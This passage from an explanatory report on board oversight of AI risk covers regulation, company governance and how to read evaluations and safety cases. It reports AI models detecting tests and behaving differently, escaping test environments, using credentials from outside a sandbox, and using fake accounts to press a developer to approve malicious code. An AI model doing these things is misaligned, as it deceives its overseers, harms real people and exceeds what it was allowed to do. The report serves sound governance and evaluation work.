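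Directors should ask for both documents, because the code does not require anyone to show them to the board. Under the code, a report counts as "confirmed" once the company has given whatever approvals its own procedures require, and those procedures might not involve any non-executives.

### The hospital's duties under the EU AI Act

If the hospital group were in the EU, its triage model would fall under a different part of the AI Act, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its "high-risk" uses. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records, design it so that people can oversee it, and tell customers how accurate it is and where it may fail. The supplier's quality system must set out what managers and other staff are accountable for. Someone must also sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, giving their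 name and position.

The hospital itself must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the model is endangering patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

None of this binds the hospital yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), an amending law the EU passed in July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as triage. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, and this later date may apply to a triage model that counts as a medical device. A board buying a model in December 2026 could still ask the supplier for the documents it will eventually have to produce. A supplier that cannot describe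 the model's known weaknesses then may still struggle to do so a year later.

| Law and its status in December 2026 | Who is responsible | Information required | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: in force | The developer; its directors and officers receive staff reports each quarter | Published safety framework, risk summaries for each new model, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, against the company |
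| New York's RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | The developer, which also names three contacts | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement covering ownership | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, against the company |
| EU rules on models with systemic risk: in force, with a voluntary code | The developer; under the code, a board committee or independent body oversees risk and named executives manage it | Safety framework, and a report giving the reasons for going ahead with each model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, against the company |
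| EU rules on high-risk systems: from December 2027 or August 2028 | The supplier, for whom a named person signs; the hospital, which assigns trained people to oversee the system | Technical records, instructions, a declaration of conformity, logs | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, against the organisation |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act: offences not yet in force | The company, its nominated individual, and senior managers who consent or connive | Safety information that the government requires, which must not be false or misleading | A fine, or up to five years in prison for an individual; up to 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury |

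### A named person who could go to prison

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Each authorised vehicle will have a company responsible for how it drives. Regulations can require that company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives the government.

Under section 24, the company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or fails to hand over safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The prosecutor need not show that the company intended to deceive, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone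 who destroys, alters or suppresses the information to keep accurate information from the government also commits an offence, and cannot use that defence.

The maximum prison term is five years. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

When the company commits a section 24 offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they can prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. They cannot rely on the company's own defence. The longer sentence applies to anyone who has committed the basic offence, so on the Act's wording the nominated individual could apparently face that too. The burden of proof would be on the accused, unlike in Tony Gibson's case in New Zealand, where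 the prosecutor had to prove his lack of diligence.

Suppose a similar law covered triage models, and a supplier told the regulator that its model ranks 1% of emergencies as routine. The supplier's engineers had also tested the model on patients who struggle to speak, and it missed 6% of emergencies in that group, but nobody included that result. A reasonable observer would want to know it. The supplier might have committed an offence even if everyone who prepared the submission believed it was fair. Its nominated individual would have to show what they had done to find missing results.

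This approach suits opaque models because a diligent person can find out which tests the company ran, what the results were, and whether the regulator received all of them, even if no one can explain why the model misses breathless patients. The law would hold that person responsible for the evidence, without requiring them to understand the model's weights.

But the company chooses the individual, who need not be a director. A board could nominate a compliance manager with little power over the engineers. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consent to the offence or connive in it, which resembles the old New Zealand test that let directors escape liability because they knew nothing. The regulations could fix this weakness by requiring a nominee senior enough to stop a submission.

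None of these offences is in force yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks section 24 as prospective, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Ministers have already brought another part of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026).

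### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, the company agreed to take him back. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

In a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, they had no real way of knowing how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She also said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.

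Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, responded for the company that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to the subject. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. In *The Economist*, he and another director, Larry Summers, rejected the former directors' claims. Altman also disputed Toner's recollection.

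The reply does not fully answer the complaint. A board may have received poor information about safety even if it dismissed its chief executive because it no longer trusted him, and not because it thought a product was dangerous. WilmerHale interviewed the people involved and examined more than 30,000 documents, so its conclusion deserves weight. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell what the review found about the statements Toner described.

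If she is right, the directors had the power to fire the chief executive but lacked the facts to judge how he was managing safety. If OpenAI is right, they misjudged him. Either way, another source of information would have helped them, such as a safety manager who reported to them directly or test records that they could compare with what he said.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, it became an independent committee without him, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair.

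The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the change, agreed not to on certain conditions. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and appoints its directors, whom it can also remove. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

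On paper, this is about as strong a power as a committee could have. But under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the ordinary decision to release a model. An internal group of safety leaders advises on that decision after reviewing reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The committee can demand reports and the board can reverse the decision, but if nobody tells the committee about a problem, the release goes ahead.

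The committee therefore depends on the company's managers and researchers for most of what it knows, as Toner's board did. Its members can ask better questions than most, since Kolter studies how AI models fail under attack. Most of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so few of the people who might halt a release could judge it entirely as outsiders.

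OpenAI does not publish the committee's minutes or briefing papers. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak frankly, and a company has good reason not to describe an unfixed weakness in public. But if the committee has never used its power, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no need to or was afraid to.

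### Anthropic's trust and its filing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outside trustees, elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), which examines the company's October 2026 filing to go public, reports that trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own.

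The trustees can choose the directors who supervise the chief executive, but that power does not let them stop the release of a particular model. If they thought a model was unsafe, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace some of them, and the model might be released first. The directors have the legal authority to stop a release, as at any Delaware company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must tell its directors and the Trust's trustees. Before February 2026, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and had to share the decision and supporting reports with the board and the Trust before going ahead. That February, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development and introduced risk reports, due every three to six months. These assess the dangers from its models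 together with its protections against those dangers. Outside readers get the reports with sensitive passages removed and cannot see how the directors or trustees responded.

A risk report is more useful to a director than a bare score because it contains an argument that someone can dispute. But the company writes the report about itself, and the same staff may also brief the board on it. A trustee who wanted an independent view would need to hear from someone who had helped with the tests and disagreed with the conclusion.

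The October filing puts directors' names to statements about risk, because US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign a registration statement. If the statement is materially false or misleading when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the directors, who can defend themselves by proving they investigated reasonably. Like the British vehicle Act, this gives a director a personal reason to check what the company says. But the law protects investors, and someone the model harmed could not use it.

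An amended version of the filing from November warns, unusually bluntly, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits suing Anthropic and its rivals quote the warning in their complaint. Such a warning helps protect the company from investors who later claim that it hid the danger. It also makes it hard for any director who signed the filing to say that nobody had raised the risk.

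### Google's internal councils

Google leaves more of the decision to management. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google prepares a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Internal bodies review the plan, such as the AGI Safety Council of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The framework does not name the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a reviewer. Google's founders, Page and Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and no outside trust elects its directors.

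Specialists on an internal council may understand a test result better than a board committee that meets a few times a year, and they can act sooner. But they work for the company that wants to release the model. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, video and driverless cars, and they may hear about a disagreement within a council only if an executive thinks it worth mentioning. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder suit about competition law. That committee could ask for a regular list of the models that came close to a threshold, with any objections from council members. Google does not publish the councils' deliberations, so outsiders do not know how often they object.

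### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the suit seeks to block the companies from developing AI models.

The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies do not fully understand their own models, know they cannot reliably control them, and continue to make them more capable. They cite autonomous cyberattacks, including one in July by AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environments. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders, including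 Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go very badly.

These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them by early December. The executives' warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person can think a technology is dangerous and still believe their own company is handling it responsibly. The incidents would be stronger evidence if the nonprofits can prove them.

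The suit differs from a claim against directors in most ways. It names companies and the foundation that controls OpenAI as defendants, but no directors or executives. The nonprofits are not suing as shareholders on a company's behalf, so they do not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim under it does not depend on what a director knew or whether a director acted in bad faith. The nonprofits want an injunction, a court order restraining the companies, while a successful Delaware claim typically ends with a payment to the company.

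A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which poses a difficulty for the nonprofits that a shareholder would not face. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but not by spending them on the lawsuit. The companies may well argue that the nonprofits would have campaigned against AI anyway.

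Even if the complaint fails, it could matter to directors. General warnings that AI is dangerous would probably not count as red flags under the test in the 2026 Boeing decision, because they do not point to particular misconduct. An account of how agents escaped a particular test environment, and of how long the company took to notice, comes much closer to being a red flag. If the board received such an account, did nothing, and agents escaped in the same way a year later, a shareholder could use the complaint to help show what the directors knew.

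## What evaluations can tell a board

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers report the results to comply with California's law and the European code, and a hospital's supplier will usually offer some before a sale. For an opaque model, these results are often the best evidence a board can get before anyone uses it. But each test supports a particular claim about safety, and directors can mistakenly treat a good result as proof of a different claim.

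### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, could find 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. It found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A laboratory's directors may hope for a low score on such a test, because it would support the claim that the model is too weak to help much with a cyberattack. The hospital's directors want a high score on their test, which measures whether the model can recognise an emergency.

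A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, simulates a model's work inside an AI company and checks whether the model sabotages safety research. A good result supports the claim that the model rarely misbehaves in situations like the simulated ones. Testers have to watch what the model does, because asking it is not enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked targets in simulations even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

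A safeguard evaluation measures whether protections hold when someone attacks them or the model makes a mistake. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They still got past the protections of every system they tested. That result supports a claim that an attack takes skilled people several hours, but not a claim that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

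The hospital group could run all three.

| Evaluation | What the hospital could do | Claim a good result supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Have the model rank past patients whose outcomes doctors know | The model can recognise emergencies like these | Nurses will act on the ranking |
| Behaviour | Repeat the cases with missing readings, or with a note calling the patient anxious | The model rarely downgrades an emergency for these reasons | It will cope with problems nobody tried |
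| Safeguards | Plant wrongly ranked patients in a simulated night shift | Nurses and automatic rules catch most errors of this kind | The model makes few errors |

Companies can blur these claims without saying anything untrue. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A capability result for one therefore applies to the other, but a safeguard result does not. Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and describes the safeguards as equally robust. Fewer blocks could mean that the filters stop fewer harmless requests or that they let more harmful ones through. To know which, a director would need the number of harmful requests that got through.

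The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the test report the company published with the model, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Given that judgment, directors can no longer rely on the model being too weak to do harm, so the case for releasing it has to rest on its behaviour and safeguards.

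### From a test to a board paper

A hospital's directors want to know whether its triage model will miss emergencies in the waiting rooms at night. The supplier cannot easily test that, so its engineers check whether the model ranks 3,000 past patients as urgent, all of whom doctors later judged to be emergencies. This is a reasonable substitute, but it leaves out the crowded waiting room and the nurse typing in a hurry. It also leaves out any patients who gave up and went home, because nobody recorded them as emergencies.

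An engineer who reads the test's 3,000 rankings can see which patients the model nearly got wrong and whether it gives the same answer twice, but a single score omits both. A manager then writes in the board paper that the model "identified 100% of emergencies in validation". The directors cannot tell from this how many patients the supplier tested, which version of the model it used, or who decided what counted as an emergency.

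Laboratories compress their results in the same way. To judge whether Mythos 5.2 could replace rare experts in developing biological weapons, Anthropic had specialists use it on demanding research tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the findings. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

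Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have crossed it. A director who reads only "threshold not crossed" misses the large time savings and the poor feasibility scores, and cannot judge how close the decision was.

### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose the model misses none of the 3,000 emergencies. It could still miss some in use, because a model that rarely fails can have a lucky run. If it misses a proportion *p* of emergencies, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of seeing *n* cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a cautious upper limit, a statistician asks what miss rate would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

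(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 0.1%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same figure and is easy to do in a meeting.

The hospital group sees 20,000 emergencies a year, so a miss rate of 0.1% means 20 missed emergencies. The model may well do better. But a model that would miss ten a year would still have about a 22% chance of a perfect score, so the test cannot rule that out. To support a limit of one missed emergency a year, the supplier would need about 60,000 emergency cases without a miss, which is three years' worth for the group.

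All of these cases must be emergencies. If the supplier had instead taken 3,000 patients from the ordinary queue, only about 300 would have been emergencies, and the upper bound would rise to 1%, or 200 missed patients a year. A board could easily mistake "no misses in 3,000 patients" for a result from 3,000 emergencies.

One miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 20 a year to about 32. Directors who insist on a perfect score therefore gain less than they might think, and they give the supplier a reason to argue that the missed patient was not an emergency.

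Board members should also find a perfect score a little surprising. A model that under-triaged only 2% of emergencies, the lowest rate in the October 2026 review of AI triage, would have practically no chance of getting 3,000 in a row right. Either this model is far better than those in the review, or its test was easier, or the supplier has defined a miss more narrowly.

### Why the true figure could be higher

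The upper bound applies only to patients like those in the test. If the supplier left out records with missing vital signs, the test would contain too few patients who were too breathless to sit still for a reading, because their records are more likely to be incomplete. Small groups are a problem even when the records are complete. If 30 of the 3,000 patients had severe asthma and the model got them all right, it could still miss almost one in ten such patients.

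The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the supplier had only 300 real patients and used software to rewrite each record in ten ways. If the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the supplier has in effect tested only 300 cases, and the limit is 200 missed emergencies a year. If the results for the ten versions agree only partly, a standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* measures how strongly their results are correlated. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 cases count as about 545 independent cases, and the limit is roughly 110 a year.

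*Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of the model's behaviour that ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios. Because many sessions shared a scenario, they give a director less evidence than 2,300 independent tests would. Errors can also cluster when a model is in use. A model that misses 20 emergencies a year might miss most of them in one week of high pollen, when many people with asthma arrive at once.

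An evaluation result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed both of the institute's simulated computer networks, one of which no model had finished before. If the hospital's supplier updates the triage model in March, the 3,000 cases it ran in February are evidence about a version the hospital no longer uses. The supplier can rerun those cases, but if its engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, the cases gradually stop testing how it handles new patients.

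### Weak attempts and leaked answers

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's abilities, such as writing better instructions, giving it tools and allowing more attempts. Testers who do too little can mistake a capable model for a weak one. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's harder network in three attempts out of ten. At that rate, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and might have reported that it could not do the task. Laboratory directors should ask how much elicitation the testers did before relying on a low score.

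The hospital has the opposite problem, because the supplier's engineers may have put more effort into getting good answers than a nurse could. They might have run each case five times and kept the most common answer, while the nurse gets one ranking. The ChatGPT Health dispute showed that the required answer format alone can completely change a triage score. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the card's headline results depend on large computing budgets or on configurations that customers cannot get, and that this is common across the industry. The hospital should ask for results from the settings it will use.

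A test set is contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in the model's training data. The vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test were already public, so a director could reasonably ask whether the training data described them and what the company did about it. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. A laboratory may then take unnecessary precautions, but a hospital could end up trusting a model that has memorised textbook cases. The hospital can protect itself by testing the model on recent records of its own patients that the supplier has never had.

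### When the model suspects a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed emissions tests because its engineers had designed the software to detect a test and cut pollution while it lasted. An AI model can learn to recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it to. It may then behave better in tests than in use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding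 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening.

The figure of 96% is alarming, but in some of those cases the model may have considered that it was being tested and then behaved as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure whether this awareness affected the model's choices, which is closer to what a board needs to know. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached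 that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious gap, because a director cannot correct a test result for an effect of unknown size. One way to estimate it is to weaken the internal signal that marks a situation as a test, run the same scenario again and compare what the model does. In an earlier system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The finding is reassuring about that model, though it may not hold for a later one. Nor can testers rely on reading what a model writes, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

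Anthropic took account of some of this uncertainty in November 2026, when it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. The company tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

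A rating of "low" is a judgement that no director could convert into an expected number of accidents. It is more informative when compared with earlier ratings. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" until the summer, when it raised the rating after AI models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the November rating. A director at the company could ask what finding would raise the rating again, and whether anyone wrote that down before the tests began.

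Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller worry for the hospital, because a model that only sorts patients may be unable to tell a test from real use. But if the supplier built it on a general-purpose language model, it could recognize a neatly written case as a test. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by running the model on real arrivals for a few weeks without showing nurses its rankings, then comparing the rankings with what happened to the patients.

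### What imperfect tests are good for

The best reason to pay for tests, despite their flaws, is that a result showing a dangerous ability is usually reliable. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability, even if the instructions were clumsy or the attempts few. The main exception is contamination, since the model may have repeated a solution it had memorised.

AISI found a behavioural problem in July 2026 while testing for something else. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts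 to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, which a human rejected.

The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and a company could try to dismiss the result for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's justifications were invalid. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nobody real would suffer. That seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes its victims are imaginary could make the same mistake outside a test.

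Tests can also compare versions of a model, because a flaw in the test that affects both versions equally matters less to the difference between them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance if there were a reasonable number of runs. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox is also large, but the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% could easily be due to chance.

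A comparison between two versions of a model holds only if testers used the same cases, settings and scoring, and if both versions were about equally likely to recognise the test. The last condition is in doubt for the Claude models. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer ones behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, users will see less improvement than the scores suggest.

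For the hospital, a better average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version of the triage model missed 60 of 3,000 emergencies and the new one misses 45. The update might have corrected 40 of the old misses and introduced 25 new ones. Nurses who had learned to watch for the old mistakes would not expect the new ones, so the board should ask for a list of the misses the update corrected and a list of those it introduced.

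Tests before release cannot show how a model will behave after months of use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that these tests are still necessary, but that the main means of control should shift towards gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling.

### A one-page summary that a director can challenge

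A director cannot rerun the test but can question a summary of it if it is detailed enough. The page below is for the hospital's board, and all its entries are invented.

| What the page must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the kind of test behind it | The model can recognise emergencies. This was a capability test, and no nurses took part |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, one attempt per patient, with the settings our hospitals will use. The supplier now sells version 4.3 |
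| Cases, and who is missing | 3,000 emergencies: 2,600 from six hospitals and 400 from a published teaching collection. The supplier left out records without vital signs |
| What counted as a miss, and who decided | A ranking of "routine" for a patient whom two senior doctors judged an emergency. The supplier's medical director settled disagreements |
| Result, in patients | No misses. The true figure could still be up to 20 missed emergencies a year, or more if the cases were related |
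| Weakest evidence | Only 30 patients had severe asthma, 25 of them from the teaching collection |
| Comparison | The previous version missed 12 of the same cases. Nobody has tested our nurses on them |
| Pass mark, and when someone set it | No more than three misses, set before the test |
| Who ran the test, and who disagrees | The supplier ran it. Our head of emergency nursing doubts that it reflects a night shift |

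On its page, a laboratory would also need to explain how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, how the model performed with and without its safeguards, how often it identified a test as a test, and how much its behavior changed when it did.

A director could challenge several entries without any technical training. The supplier tested version 4.2 but sells 4.3. The pass mark also looks generous, because three misses would have been compatible with about 52 missed emergencies a year. The 400 published cases may have been in the training data, so the director might ask for the results without them. Excluding them raises the overall limit only from 20 missed emergencies a year to 23, but it leaves just five patients with severe asthma. Even though the model ranked all five correctly, it could still be missing 45% of such patients.

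## What a safety case adds and how a board should test it

The hospital's directors cannot tell from even a flawless result on 3,000 old records whether patients will be safe at 2 am. A safety case can help them judge that. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as a limit on how many emergencies the hospital will miss, and describes the operating setting in which the claim holds. It then gives the argument (the reasons to believe the claim) and the evidence for each reason. It also lists unproven assumptions and known objections, with replies to the objections. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) has a shorter list: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

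Boards often get evidence without an argument for why it shows the system is safe. For example, directors might receive a board pack containing test scores, a staffing table and a supplier's certificate, and have to work out the argument for themselves.

### Reactors, oil rigs and railways

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Railways and the armed forces adopted the method too. Under a safety case regime, the operator must explain why its own plant is safe, and the regulator can dispute the explanation, whereas under a prescriptive rule an inspector checks details such as whether a valve is of the approved type. Safety cases suit technologies that change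 faster than anyone can write rules for them.

British operators generally have to reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. New Zealand's safety Act sets a similar test for organisations. Engineers begin the safety case during design and keep revising it until the plant is scrapped.

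Feakins and colleagues complain that people writing safety cases for advanced AI use the name but leave out much of this. Many of the AI cases cover only the release and amount to a report that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before delivery are one step among many.

### A short case for the triage model

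The hospital group's top claim is that no more than 20 emergency patients a year will be left waiting because the model ranked them as routine. Three claims support it. All the figures are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model ranks no more than 1% of emergencies as routine, or 200 patients a year | The supplier's 3,000 test cases, and a four-week trial on the group's own arrivals with the rankings hidden from nurses, which found seven misses among 1,500 emergencies | Future patients will resemble these |
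| Nurse override: nurses catch at least 90% of those errors, leaving 20 | Managers planted 200 wrongly ranked patients in simulated shifts, and nurses caught 188 | Nurses have three minutes to recheck each ranking |
| Monitoring: if either figure gets worse, the hospital will find out within a month and act | A monthly count of how often nurses overrule the model | Fewer overrides mean fewer errors |

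The supplier's test had no misses, which would support a stricter limit than 1%, but the hospital allows for more misses because the test left out some patients.

A director can now see what the top claim depends on: 20,000 emergencies × 1% × 10% = 20. The calculation assumes that nurses catch the model's real errors as often as they caught the planted ones, which separate reports on the software and the staffing would hide. Real errors may be harder to spot, because a patient who looks well enough to mislead the model may mislead the nurse too.

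### When the nurses have no time

Suppose 40% of emergencies arrive on shifts so busy that nurses accept most rankings with a click and catch only 20% of the errors. On quiet shifts they still catch 90%. Of the 200 patients the model ranks too low, 120 arrive on quiet shifts, where nurses miss 12. The other 80 arrive on busy shifts, where nurses miss 64. Nurses therefore miss 76 patients a year, almost four times the limit, although the model is as accurate as the supplier promised.

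The monitoring also fails. Nurses who click through the rankings record fewer overrides, so the monthly count falls, and a manager could report this to the board as a sign that the model is improving. Checking how the model ranked patients who later collapsed would avoid this problem, because it does not rely on the same tired nurses.

Directors can test this assumption without understanding the model. Rechecking 200,000 patients for three minutes each takes 10,000 hours a year, about the working time of six full-time nurses. If the staffing budget doesn't cover those hours, the directors know the case is wrong without another evaluation.

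### Three arguments for advanced AI

A laboratory has to address a different concern, that its model could help cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes three ways to argue that the model won't.

The simplest argument is inability, which means the model is not capable enough to cause the harm even if someone wants it to. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, partly because the model was still well below the ability of Anthropic's human researchers. This argument weakens as models improve. It also doesn't help the hospital, where the harm comes from what the model cannot do.

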